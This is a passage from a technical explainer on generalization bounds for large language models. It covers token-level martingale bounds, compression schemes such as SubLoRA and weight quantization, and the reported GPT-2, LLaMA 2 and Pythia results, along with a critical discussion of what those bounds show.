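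The sample introduces another source of bad luck, because the chosen documents could be easier than the rest of the training set. A second margin covers this. If R̂ₙ(h) is the average loss on n documents picked at random from the m in the training set, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂ₙ(h) + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/(sδ))) / 2m ) + Δ · √( ln(1/((1 − s)δ)) / 2n )

where s = n/(n + m) divides the permitted failure probability between the two margins. The description length appears only in the first. The model is already finished when the researchers pick the evaluation documents, so for this step it counts as a model chosen in advance, and the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality applies.

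With 10,000 documents and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.012 times Δ, which is 1.2 percentage points for an error rate, or 0.23 bits for the loss at α = 0.1. The middle term hardly changes. Lotfi and colleagues call the extra penalty negligible, which is fair compared with a bound of 12.12 bits. The penalty depends on the number of documents evaluated, not their share of the training set, so 10,000 are enough even for a much larger collection.

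The formula omits a small correction. The researchers chose α from eight candidate values by comparing bounds on the same 10,000 documents, so the last term should strictly include a union bound over those values, which would add about 0.07 bits.

### Tokens as data points

A document-level bound counts each document as one observation, so 9 billion tokens in 8 million documents, or about 1,100 tokens per document, provide 8 million observations. Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A non-vacuous document-level bound therefore requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which they say severely degrades its performance.

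We could try to make tokens independent by listing every pair of a context (the text before a token) and the token that follows it, then training the model on a random selection of these pairs. The ordinary inequality would then apply, but the guarantee would only cover the remaining pairs on the list. This would also require a different training procedure, because developers train language models on continuous text.

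Lotfi and colleagues instead used a result about martingales, which describe a gambler's running total in a fair game. In a fair game, the expected gain from the next round is always zero, given the past. The rounds need not be independent, because the stakes in each round may depend on everything that has happened so far.

We turn text into a fair game by comparing the model's loss on each token with its expected loss given the tokens before it. Treat each word as one token, and suppose the source continues "The museum is closed on" with "Mondays" three times out of four and "Tuesdays" otherwise. The model gives "Mondays" probability 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, and "Tuesdays" probability 1/32, for a loss of 5 bits. Its expected loss is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 bits. The actual loss is 1 bit below this for "Mondays" and 3 bits above it for "Tuesdays", and these differences average to zero because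 "Mondays" comes three times as often. The differences also average to zero after any other context, however good or bad the model's predictions are.

Write Zᵢ for the expected loss on token i, given the text before it, minus the actual loss. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to martingales, limits how far the average of these differences can drift from zero. For a model fixed in advance and m tokens,

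probability that (Z₁ + … + Zₘ)/m exceeds t ≤ exp( −2mt² / Δ̂² )

Each token may have its own interval width Δᵢ, which is what allows α to vary, and Δ̂ is the square root of the average of Δᵢ². Apart from that, this is Hoeffding's inequality with tokens in place of documents. The union bound over all candidate models carries over unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate h then satisfies

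(1/m) Σᵢ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) | x₍<ᵢ₎ ] ≤ −(1/m) Σᵢ log₂ p_h(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) + Δ̂ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The first term on the right is the ordinary training risk per token. On the left, x₍<ᵢ₎ is the text that preceded token i in the training data, and Xᵢ is a new token drawn from the source to follow it. E is the average over such draws. The training sequence consists of documents separated by markers, and the researchers prevented the model from looking back past the latest marker. A token's context is therefore the earlier part of its own document.

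The uncompressed GPT-2 shows how much this helps. With 16 bits per weight and 8 million documents, the penalty on its error rate was 9.3. With 9 billion tokens it is

√( 1.38 billion / 18 billion ) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points. For the loss in bits at α = 0.1, the penalty is about 5.2 bits. GPT-2's loss on new text is about 4.35 bits, and if its training risk is similar, the sum stays well below the 15.62 bits of a blind guess. The description length at which the error penalty reaches 100 points rises from 23 million bits to 26 billion. Models can therefore keep most of what they have learned and still get a non-vacuous bound, and the methods Lotfi and colleagues used for this included simply storing a finished model's weights at lower precision.

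### New tokens after old contexts

Azuma's inequality can be used even though tokens depend on each other, because the bound subtracts each token's loss from its expected loss given the preceding text. When a training document is hard for the model, both losses are high for one token after another, and the subtraction cancels the difficulty they share. It also removes the effect of chance in which documents ended up in the training set.

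A guarantee about new text must also cover that luck. Lotfi and colleagues state that the token-level bound ensures generalization on contexts from the training set "but not on data with contexts that are different."

A contrived model shows how much this can matter. Suppose we attach a list of fingerprints to the 16-bit GPT-2, each a 30-bit number computed from the first 20 tokens of a training document. The altered model predicts normally for the first 20 tokens of any document. After that, it continues normally if the document's fingerprint is on the list and guesses blindly if it is not. It is barely better than chance on new documents, because fewer than 1% of them would match a fingerprint by accident. But redrawing a later token in a training document leaves its fingerprint unchanged. The altered model therefore makes the same predictions as GPT-2 in every training context, and the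 left side of the token-level bound is the same for both.

For 8 million documents, the list takes up 240 million bits, which raises the error penalty from 0.28 to 0.29. The token-level bound therefore gives almost the same guarantee for GPT-2 as for the altered model, which fails on nearly every new document. A document-level bound would be vacuous for the altered model, because 30 bits per document is about ten times the most that bound allows.

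Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce such a model, but the proof makes no assumptions about training, so we need some other reason to believe that a real model performs as well in new contexts as in old ones.

Lotfi and colleagues give two arguments that their quantity is still meaningful. One is that the next token is usually hard to predict even when the context is known, because many words have synonyms and a new sentence can begin in many ways. They measured the entropy of the next token, which is the average number of bits needed to record it, in contexts from Amber, a public training set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The true distribution of next tokens is unknown, so they used the predictions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 as a stand-in. Entropy was high for many tokens. It tended to fall through a passage, but it was as high at the 768th token as at the 128th.

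If eight continuations are equally likely, a model that has memorized the one in its training data will be wrong in seven redraws out of eight. A low token-level risk is therefore good evidence against rote recitation. The true entropy is probably lower than this estimate, because LLaMA 2 also spreads its predictions when it has not learned facts that would determine the next token. But even a perfect measurement of entropy would only address memorized next tokens, and a model can fail on new documents without reciting anything, as the GPT-2 with the fingerprint list does.

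The other argument is that token-level risk correlates with performance on standard language tests. The researchers compared an approximation of this risk with the scores OpenAI had published for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Some tests measure accuracy, for example in guessing the last word of a passage. Others measure perplexity, which expresses the model's loss as an effective number of equally likely choices. The approximation had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy and a 99.1% correlation with average perplexity.

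These percentages come from only four models in one family, and almost anything that changes steadily with model size would correlate about as well. The logarithm of the parameter count alone has a correlation of about 97% with both averages. The approximation also differs noticeably from the quantity in the theorem. The researchers used LLaMA 2 to sample 10,000 next tokens for Amber contexts and measured GPT-2's loss on them, so the result partly reflects how closely GPT-2 agrees with another language model. GPT-2 was also trained on a different dataset, WebText, so most of the Amber contexts were presumably new to it. The experiment therefore can't show whether performance in training contexts carries over to new ones.

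An appendix to the paper reports that the bounds correlate with test results at 98.9% for perplexity and 99.4% for error, but this covers only three heavily compressed models. For the published GPT-2 models stored at low precision, the bounds rose from 7.61 bits for the smallest model to 10.47 for the third-smallest, while test scores improved with size. The correlations make it plausible that a model with a lower loss on redrawn tokens is also more capable, but they do not settle the question of new contexts.

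Fixed contexts are less of a limitation in some applications. Biologists who design therapeutic antibodies often start from a known sequence of amino acids and look for promising changes at particular positions. Lotfi and colleagues argue that if the known sequences come from the training set, predicting a new amino acid after a context seen in training is close to what these biologists need.

Finzi and colleagues' 2025 bound limits the same token-level quantity with a sharper inequality. For general text, they find it intuitive that success in training contexts should extend to full sequences, but they concede that this step is not yet fully understood. Lotfi and colleagues suggest combining the independence between documents with the martingale structure inside them. Two theoretical papers from 2026 cover new contexts, with limitations. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token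 Prediction in a Language Model* gives a guarantee for new documents, but it assumes a particular mathematical model of how text arises and considers only the last token of each document.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) counts every token in a set of independent sequences and compares the training loss with the loss on a fresh copy of the set. It assumes that the influence of earlier tokens fades over time, and the bound is weaker when this happens more slowly. The bound limits only the average gap over possible training runs, not the gap for a single trained model. The main term in its penalty is proportional to 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the number of preceding tokens the model uses. For GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, this factor is 2,049, which is much larger than the roughly 34-fold reduction in the penalty from counting tokens instead of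 documents.

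## Counting the bits in a model's weights

At 16 bits per weight, the smallest GPT-2 takes nearly a hundred times as many bits as a non-vacuous document-level bound allows. Lotfi and colleagues got below this limit by restricting the model before training, so that tens of thousands of numbers determined all 124 million weights. For token-level bounds, training a model normally and then rounding its weights was enough.

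### Training fewer numbers

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A typical matrix in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the starting matrix W₀ fixed and trains only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + UV

If U has 768 rows and 4 columns, and V has 4 rows and 768 columns, together they contain 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many as the full matrix. This rank-4 correction reduces each input to four numbers and builds its output from those four, so it is much cruder than changing every weight freely.

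LoRA was designed for fine-tuning, where W₀ comes from a model that already works, but Lotfi and colleagues used it to train from scratch. Their W₀ is random noise that the decoder regenerates from a seed, so it adds almost nothing to the length of the description. They applied the corrections to the output layer and to two of the matrices in each attention layer, which combines information from different tokens. All other weights kept their random starting values. At rank 4, this leaves about 350,000 numbers to train.

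Their earlier work on image classifiers had used a random subspace instead. Put all D weights of the network in one long list θ, with starting values θ₀. Training adjusts a short list w of d numbers, and a fixed random matrix P with D rows and d columns spreads their effect over the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Changing one number in w moves all the weights at once in that number's own random direction. P also comes from a seed, so the description only has to contain w. For 124 million weights and 25,000 numbers in w, P would have about 3 trillion entries, too many to store. Lotfi and colleagues therefore built it as a Kronecker product of two random matrices with fewer than 2 million entries each. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces every entry of A with a copy of B multiplied by that entry, and a computer can apply the result without writing it out in full.

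SubLoRA combines the two methods by letting the sliders control the LoRA matrices:

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

Here P turns w into the entries of all the U and V matrices. The LoRA function then multiplies each pair and adds the product to its corresponding weight matrix in the network.

### From numbers to bits

The numbers in w still have to be encoded as a string of bits. Lotfi and colleagues allowed only 11 or 17 distinct values and rounded each number to the nearest one. They did this during a final stage of training so that the model could adapt before the rounding became final. In this stage, the network predicted with the rounded numbers while training adjusted both the underlying numbers and the permitted values.

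With 11 permitted values, a fixed-length code takes log₂ 11, or 3.46, bits per number. Arithmetic coding takes fewer if some values are more common than others, because it spends fewer bits on the common ones. If value k makes up a share pₖ of the list, the average cost per number is close to the entropy,

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For example, if half of the numbers have the same value and the other ten values share the rest equally, H is 2.66 bits. The decoder also needs a table of the L permitted values and their frequencies, which brings the total to about

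d · H(p) + L · (16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

If each of the 25,000 numbers takes one of 11 values, the table needs about 340 bits and the whole description at most 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. With 8 million documents and a smoothing share α of 0.1, the penalty for a description this long is about 1.2 bits per token. Without the subspace, the 350,000 numbers of rank-4 LoRA would need up to 1.2 million bits, and the penalty would be 4.3 bits per token.

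### The first bounds for GPT-2

Lotfi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture on OpenWebText with each method and computed document-level bounds. The table's top-100 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the actual token is not among the model's 100 most likely tokens.

| | SubLoRA | LoRA alone | Subspace alone | Original model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on loss (bits per token) | 12.12 | 13.09 | 14.59 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
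| Loss on held-out text | 10.53 | 11.21 | 13.85 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| Bound on first-guess error (%) | 96.41 | 100 | 96.52 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Bound on top-100 error (%) | 58.34 | 67.26 | 75.95 | 100 | 99.80 |

The bound for SubLoRA is fairly tight, at only 1.59 bits above the compressed model's loss on held-out text. But that loss is 6.18 bits above the original GPT-2's, so most of the gap between the bound and GPT-2's actual loss comes from compression damaging the model. The damage is obvious in generated text, where the original model writes plausible sports news and a SubLoRA sample contains the words "The UK I The, are on the the under".

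The two 2024 papers disagree about the document-level bounds for LoRA used on its own. The token-level paper describes the bound on the loss as vacuous, but the original table lists it as 13.09 bits, which is better than guessing, and only the bound on first-guess error was vacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues also trained models on text with the tokens shuffled within each sequence. Such a model can learn which words are common and which occur together, but not how they are ordered. The bounds got worse, and the one on first-guess error became vacuous. This suggests that the models trained on normal text had learned something about word order. It is only weak evidence about whether order helps a model generalize, because shuffled text is harder for any model to predict, including a perfect one. The bounds on the loss and on top-100 error stayed non-vacuous even for shuffled text, so a model can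 get a non-vacuous bound without learning any grammar.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 with SubLoRA on two yes-or-no tasks. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Starting from the pretrained GPT-2, they obtained error bounds of 35.27% for QQP and 38.89% for CoLA. Starting from random weights, they got 71.72% and 53.42%. They describe this as a quantitative certificate of the value of pretraining, and the comparison supports that. As guarantees for the two tasks, the bounds are weaker than a comparison with the 50% error of random guessing suggests, because the answers are unbalanced. Always answering "no" on QQP is wrong about 37% of the time, and always answering "yes" on CoLA is wrong about 30% of the time.

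### Larger models under SubLoRA

The first paper claims that larger models are more compressible and generalize better. Lotfi and colleagues applied SubLoRA to five GPT-2-style models and obtained bounds on the loss of 12.12 bits for the model with 124 million parameters, 11.96 for 354 million, 11.95 for 458 million, 12.10 for 773 million and 12.01 for 849 million. The four larger models all had lower bounds than the smallest, but by at most 0.17 bits, and the bounds do not fall steadily with size. All four did slightly worse than the smallest on top-100 error.

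The comparison is also uneven because they tuned the smallest model over their full grid of settings but could try only four combinations for each of the others. They point out that the larger models' best achievable bounds are therefore probably lower than the published ones. That may be true, and it is a reason to expect a trend, but it isn't evidence of one. Across a wider range of sizes, their bounds on classification error were consistently better for smaller models. Larger models did best on a different measure, the length of the model's description plus the number of bits needed to encode the entire training set using the model.

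"More compressible" has a narrow meaning here. The length of a SubLoRA description depends on the number of trained parameters, so a network with seven times as many weights but the same number of trained parameters needs no more bits. The experiment shows that training 25,000 or 50,000 parameters can work about as well for a large network as for a small one. It does not show whether a normally trained large model has a shorter description than a small one, and Lotfi and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

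### Spending more bits

Counting tokens instead of documents lowered the SubLoRA bound only to 10.49 bits. The penalty had become small, but the model still predicted text badly. Lotfi and colleagues therefore looked for codes that use more bits but harm its predictions less. They extended LoRA to all the fully connected layers, allowed ranks up to 256, and trained the small sets of weights that the first version had left at their starting values.

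They also tried two other ways to build a large matrix out of fewer numbers. One is the Kronecker product, this time for the trained weights themselves. A 24 × 24 matrix and a 32 × 32 matrix together have 1,600 entries, and their Kronecker product is a full 768 × 768 matrix. The result is very repetitive because it consists of 576 scaled copies of the 32 × 32 matrix.

Monarch matrices are less constrained. A Monarch matrix multiplies its input by a set of small blocks, reorders the results, and multiplies them by a second set. For a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2, we could use 24 blocks of size 32 × 32 and then 32 blocks of size 24 × 24. The reordering sends the 32 outputs of each block in the first set to 32 different blocks in the second, so every input can affect every output. The blocks contain 43,008 numbers in total, about 7% as many as the full matrix.

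All the token-level bounds below are for GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters (before compression) on OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens.

| Code | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on first-guess error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA, original version | 10.49 | 90.44 |
| SubLoRA, extended version | 10.44 | 89.38 |
| Kronecker with subspace | 10.02 | 88.75 |
| Kronecker | 8.03 | 80.80 |
| LoRA, extended version | 7.85 | 78.15 |
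| Monarch | 7.65 | 75.87 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 with rounded weights | 7.61 | 74.82 |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 99.99 |

The random subspace made the first bounds possible, but using it now makes bounds 2 to 3 bits worse. It shortens the description of the weights, which no longer tightens the bound much, and it reduces the model's accuracy, which loosens the bound more. Some of the improvement over the original SubLoRA comes from changes other than the code for the weights, such as letting the smoothing share vary from token to token.

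### Rounding a finished model

OpenAI's own GPT-2 has the lowest bound in the table. Lotfi and colleagues rounded its weights to a small set of values, without the special pretraining that the other codes need (five days on four GPUs for each model). At 16 bits per weight, its penalty would be about 5.2 bits and its bound about 9.7 bits. Rounding lowered the bound to 7.61 bits. The rounded model writes fluent English, such as an invented press release about brain inflammation, so the guarantee now applies to a model that someone might use.

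Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains to find out what kind of knowledge a bound of 7.6 bits reflects. A Markov chain of order k looks up the last k tokens in a table and predicts the next one from how often each token followed them in the training text. They also trained versions of GPT-2 that could use only the last k tokens, and rounded their weights in the same way.

| Preceding tokens visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
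|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for rounded GPT-2 (bits per token) | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Bound for Markov chain (bits per token) | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

The best Markov chain, which predicts each token from the one before it, has a bound of 10.5 bits. GPT-2's bound is almost 3 bits lower, so it reflects more than the frequencies of tokens and token pairs. The original SubLoRA model's token-level bound is 10.49 bits, no better than the Markov chain's.

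The longer Markov chains are weak baselines. Lotfi and colleagues fitted them to only a million tokens, which they say was enough for performance to converge, and stored them in a simple format. At order 4, the bound exceeds 18.9 bits, the highest loss the smoothed chain can have. A more compact model of short word sequences might have a much lower bound. Extending GPT-2's context from 4 tokens to 1,024 lowers its bound by only 0.3 bits, so nearly all of what the bound certifies is short-range prediction. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless take the comparison with Markov chains as a sign of how well GPT-2 captures long-range correlations.

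Their memorization experiment also used rounding, which made GPT-2 models forget random integer sequences much faster than rule-based ones. Each training set had 984 sequences of length 30. Even if every integer in the random set were different, storing the whole set would take fewer than half a million bits. The rounded models still had 124 million weights with 25 or more permitted values each, so a lack of space can't explain why they forgot the random sequences. More likely, memorized details depend on exact weight values, which rounding changes, while a learned rule survives small errors. The experiment does not measure how many bits the memorized details or the rule need.

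### LLaMA models at two bits per weight

For models with billions of parameters, Lotfi and colleagues used versions of Meta's LLaMA models that others had already compressed with a method called QuIP#. At two bits, each weight has only four possible values on average, and rounding every weight to the nearest one would do serious damage. QuIP, the method on which QuIP# builds, instead chooses the rounded matrix Ŵ to keep a layer's outputs close to the original ones. It minimizes the average of

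‖(Ŵ − W)x‖²

over inputs x from a sample of text. Before rounding, it also multiplies the weights by random orthogonal matrices, which spreads unusually large values over many entries, and the decoder reverses this afterwards. QuIP# uses a faster version of this step and rounds weights in groups. To get the description length, Lotfi and colleagues compressed the resulting files with gzip, an ordinary compression program, and counted the bits.

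They computed the bounds on Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens, though they don't know whether Meta trained the models on the same text. All the bounds beat the 14.97 bits of a blind guess, but they get worse as the models grow. We can see why by estimating the penalty. If we ignore the small terms, a description of C bits and m tokens give

penalty ≈ Δ · √( C ln 2 / 2m ) ≈ 0.59 · Δ · √(C/m)

so all that matters, apart from Δ, is the number of description bits per training token. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes Δ about 18.1 bits at α = 0.1. At two bits per weight, the model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 billion bits, or 0.012 bits per token, and the penalty is about 1.2 bits.

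| LLaMA 2 model | Description bits per token, at 2 bits per weight | Estimated penalty (bits) | Bound at 2 bits per weight | Bound at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.012 | 1.2 | 4.28 | 4.49 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.022 | 1.6 | 4.51 | 4.96 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.117 | 3.6 | 6.39 (6.14 in the appendix) | 7.33 |

Multiplying the number of weights by ten multiplies the penalty by √10, or about 3.2. The largest model predicts the text better, but the training losses that Lotfi and colleagues plotted for the LLaMA models range only from about 2.6 to 3.0 bits. A better fit can therefore lower the bound by less than half a bit, while the larger penalty raises it by about 2.5 bits. The largest model would need a training set of 12 trillion tokens to have the same penalty as the smallest. Its high bound is not evidence that the 70-billion-parameter model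 generalizes worse.

The main table and the appendix give different bounds for that model, one 6.14 and the other 6.39. The correct value is probably 6.14, because the error rates listed with 6.39 are identical to those of the chat version, whose bound is 6.40. The argument holds for either value.

Storing the weights more precisely doesn't improve the bound. Going from two to four bits per weight raised the largest model's estimated penalty by 1.5 bits and its bound by about 1.2, so the more accurate weights offset only a small part of the added penalty. Every LLaMA model had its lowest bound on the loss at two bits per weight, the coarsest setting available.

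The chat versions of LLaMA 2, which Meta fine-tuned for dialogue, have bounds about 0.25 bits higher than the base models at all three sizes. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning hurts generalization on next-token prediction. But a chat model has as many weights as its base model and takes up about the same space, so their penalties should be nearly equal. The difference must come almost entirely from the loss on Amber's text, which can be measured directly without a bound. As one would expect, a model tuned for conversation predicts web pages and source code a little less well. The result does not show that chat models memorize more or that they generalize worse in conversation.

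Models of antibody sequences show the same conflict between size and penalty. Lotfi and colleagues trained three of them, with 94, 212 and 377 million parameters, and obtained bounds of 1.62, 2.06 and 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing. The largest model had the weakest guarantee but the lowest loss on held-out sequences, so choosing the model with the best bound would mean rejecting the one that performed best.

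A better rounding method would not remove the main obstacle, which is that the code gets longer as the number of weights grows. *Requential Coding* (2026) compares its own bounds with those from an idealized version of this approach that rounds every weight to 4 bits with no loss of performance. Even under that assumption, the rounded models had competitive bounds only if they were small and had trained on far more text than is usual for their size. When each weight takes a fixed number of bits, a larger model can keep its penalty down only if its training data grow with it. The alternative is a code whose length does not depend on the number of weights.

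## Why the guarantee can improve as models grow

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi and colleagues worked out how the bound changes when model size and data grow together in the proportion that makes the best use of a computing budget.

Finzi and colleagues divide a model's population risk into three parts: the randomness in text that no model could predict, the model's failure to fit its training data as well as possible, and the generalization gap. Larger training runs have kept reducing the total. If the generalization gap shrank more slowly than the failure to fit, it would eventually make up most of the avoidable loss. Nobody has seen that happen yet, and they wanted a bound that predicts it won't.

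### Twenty tokens per parameter

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that many language models were too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. In the test described in *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey of efficiency methods, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It did better than Gopher, an earlier model that took the same computation to train but had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, or about one per parameter.

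The best ratio hardly depends on the budget. For a model with N parameters that sees each of D training tokens once, the loss approximately follows

loss ≈ E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where E is the unpredictable part and the other constants come from fitting many training runs. The computation is proportional to N times D, so for a given budget, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. The best split balances the last two terms. Because the fitted exponents α and β are almost equal, this balance falls at nearly the same ratio of N to D for every budget, about 1 to 20. A budget 100 times as large therefore pays for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

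Compute-optimal training uses 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes four bits, the model's description comes to 0.2 bits per training token, whatever the model's size. Many developers train smaller models on more tokens than this ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. This lowers the number of parameters per token, so it can only tighten the bounds.

### Two ways a sample can mislead

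A constant ratio keeps the penalty from growing, but Azuma's inequality does not show that the penalty shrinks, because it uses only the width Δ of the interval that contains the loss. Finzi and colleagues also use how much the loss varies within that interval.

They measure loss in nats and express the penalty through the complexity per token, C. (In earlier sections, C was the total number of bits.) For a description of L bits,

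C = ( L ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / D

The union bound then allows the model a failure probability of e^(−CD). We can see what this permits by looking at two ways a training sample could make a model look better than it is.

One reason the average loss over D tokens can be too low is chance. If the loss has standard deviation σ, the probability that the average is too low by t is roughly exp(−Dt²/2σ²), which equals the permitted failure probability when t = σ√(2C). Azuma's inequality must hold even for the largest standard deviation possible within the interval, Δ/2, so it gives t = Δ√(C/2).

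The other is a large loss on rare tokens that the sample misses. Suppose the model has an excess loss of Δ on a fraction p of tokens and does well on the rest. The probability that the sample contains none of the bad tokens is about e^(−pD). If p is smaller than C, this probability exceeds the permitted failure probability, so the guarantee has to allow for such a sample. The missed losses can then add as much as ΔC to the population risk.

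A bound that treats the two cases separately has the form

gap ≤ ΔC + S√C

where S measures the variation of the loss. (The paper writes Σ.) Since C is well below 1, it is much smaller than its square root: if C is 1/100, √C is 1/10. The large factor Δ now multiplies C, and only the variation multiplies √C. If the loss varies little, the bound on the gap shrinks almost in proportion to C.

### Measuring the variation

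David Freedman proved an inequality of this type for martingales in 1975, but it requires the true variance of the loss given the preceding text. That variance depends on the true probabilities of the next token, which are unknown. Finzi and colleagues replaced the unknown average loss with the average loss if the next token were drawn from the model's own predictions.

Suppose the model gives "Mondays" a probability of 1/2 and "Tuesdays" and "Sundays" 1/4 each. Its losses on them are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so its expected loss under these probabilities is 1.5 bits. The actual loss is 0.5 bits lower than this if the next word is "Mondays" and 0.5 bits higher if it is either of the others. We can calculate these differences for every token in the training set without knowing how often museums close on Mondays.

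Write Xₖ for the loss on token k and Yₖ for the model's expected loss. For any fixed t between 0 and 1/Δ, the proof multiplies together one factor per token,

exp( t · (true expected loss − Xₖ) − v( t · (Yₖ − Xₖ) ) ), where v(x) = x − ln(1 + x)

Given the preceding text, each factor has an expected value of at most 1. The running product therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a game that never favors him, and a result called Ville's inequality says that such a fortune ever reaches 1/ε times its starting value with probability at most ε. Taking logarithms and setting ε to e^(−CD) gives

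gap ≤ C/t + (1/t) · average of v( t · (Yₖ − Xₖ) )

For small x, v(x) is close to x²/2. If W is the average squared difference between Yₖ and Xₖ, the right side is then about C/t + tW/2. This would be smallest at t = √(2C/W), where it equals √(2CW), the penalty for ordinary luck. But t can't exceed 1/Δ, so the first term is at least ΔC, the penalty for rare disasters. S√C is the right side at the best permitted t, minus ΔC.

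The proof requires t to be fixed in advance, so the researchers tried 1,000 values and used a union bound to cover them all. This adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the length of the whole description. They also proved that S is at most 2√W, but searching over t directly gave values of S about five times smaller than this limit.

The bound holds even if the model's expectations are inaccurate. A badly calibrated model has larger differences between expected and actual loss, which raises S and loosens the bound.

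### The bound and its terms

The main theorem applies this inequality to a model *h* and a rounded version *q* that stores each weight in *b* bits. It also uses prediction smoothing to limit the worst loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smoothed and rounded model has a token-level population risk of at most

R̂(h) + C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + ( R̂(q) − R̂(h) )

where V is the size of the vocabulary and

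C = (N/D) · b ln 2 + (1/D) · ln(1,000/δ)

The second part of C is negligible when there are billions of tokens. R̂(h) is the training risk of the original model, before any rounding or smoothing, and the other four terms make up the penalty.

C ln V accounts for possible rare, very large losses, since ln V is the loss from a uniform random guess. S√C, which the paper calls loss variation, accounts for ordinary chance variation in the loss. The smoothing cost, √(2C), includes the harm smoothing does to good predictions and the amount by which the worst smoothed loss still exceeds ln V. The last term, the quantization gap, is the increase in training risk caused by rounding.

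Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter. They round C to 1/9 and take 1/10 as a typical value for both S and the quantization gap.

| Term | Value in the example (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Worst case, C ln V | 1.22 |
| Loss variation, S√C | 0.03 |
| Smoothing cost, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | 0.10 |
| Sum | about 1.8 |

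The worst-case term and the smoothing term make up more than 90% of the penalty. With a training risk of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, compared with 10.8 nats for uniform random guessing. The value used for S is optimistic, because the paper's measurements never fall much below 0.3. Using 0.3 would raise the penalty to about 1.9 nats.

For the same description length and a smoothing share of 0.1, Azuma's inequality gives a penalty of about 3.2 nats before the quantization gap is added. The first three terms in the table add up to 1.7 nats, so the new inequality nearly halves the penalty.

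### The Pythia experiment

To evaluate the bound, Finzi and colleagues needed models with public training data and checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. They used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on a text collection called the Pile. For each model size, they chose the checkpoint that had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget.

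The two smallest models reach this point early in training, when few checkpoints exist, so the researchers interpolated between the available ones. They rounded all weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard quantization method, and set δ to 0.01. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did not quantize properly, so they left it out of the comparison across sizes. They suspect this was because its checkpoint came from the end of training, after the learning rate had dropped.

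For the remaining models, the bound fell as size increased, in parallel with the training loss. The quantization gap also fell. The loss variation followed the curve

S ≈ 0.27 + 8,337 · N^(−0.54)

so it falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, toward a floor of 0.27. Finzi and colleagues presume that the floor reflects the unpredictability of text itself, since even a perfect model would have a low loss on some tokens and a high loss on others.

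At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.139. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, C ln V is then 1.50 nats and the smoothing term is 0.53 nats. All three values are the same for every model size. We can combine them with the fitted curve to estimate how the penalty changes with size, leaving out the quantization gap.

| Parameters | S from the fitted curve | Loss variation, S√C (nats) | Penalty without quantization gap (nats) |
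|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.39 | 0.14 | 2.17 |
| 7 billion | 0.31 | 0.12 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.27 | 0.10 | 2.13 |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, but most of the decrease happens below a billion parameters, and at this precision the penalty cannot fall below about 2.1 nats. Any further improvement in the bound has to come from a smaller quantization gap or a lower training loss.

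### Why the LLaMA 2 bounds went the other way

The LLaMA 2 bounds from Lotfi and colleagues got worse as the models grew because the data set stayed the same size, so the smallest model had about 170 tokens per parameter and the largest had about 17. If all three models had 20 tokens per parameter and the same number of bits per weight, they would have the same C.

The sharper inequality would still have given the 7-billion-parameter model a better guarantee than the 70-billion-parameter model. At two bits per weight, its two main terms, C ln V and the smoothing penalty, add up to about 0.3 bits for the smaller model and 1.8 bits for the larger one. Both totals are well below the corresponding penalties from Azuma's inequality, but they differ by about 1.5 bits, while the larger model fits the text better by at most half a bit.

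The Pythia bounds fall as models grow, but like the LLaMA 2 bounds, they are only upper limits, so this does not show that the true generalization gap shrinks.

### How much of the small gap the bound explains

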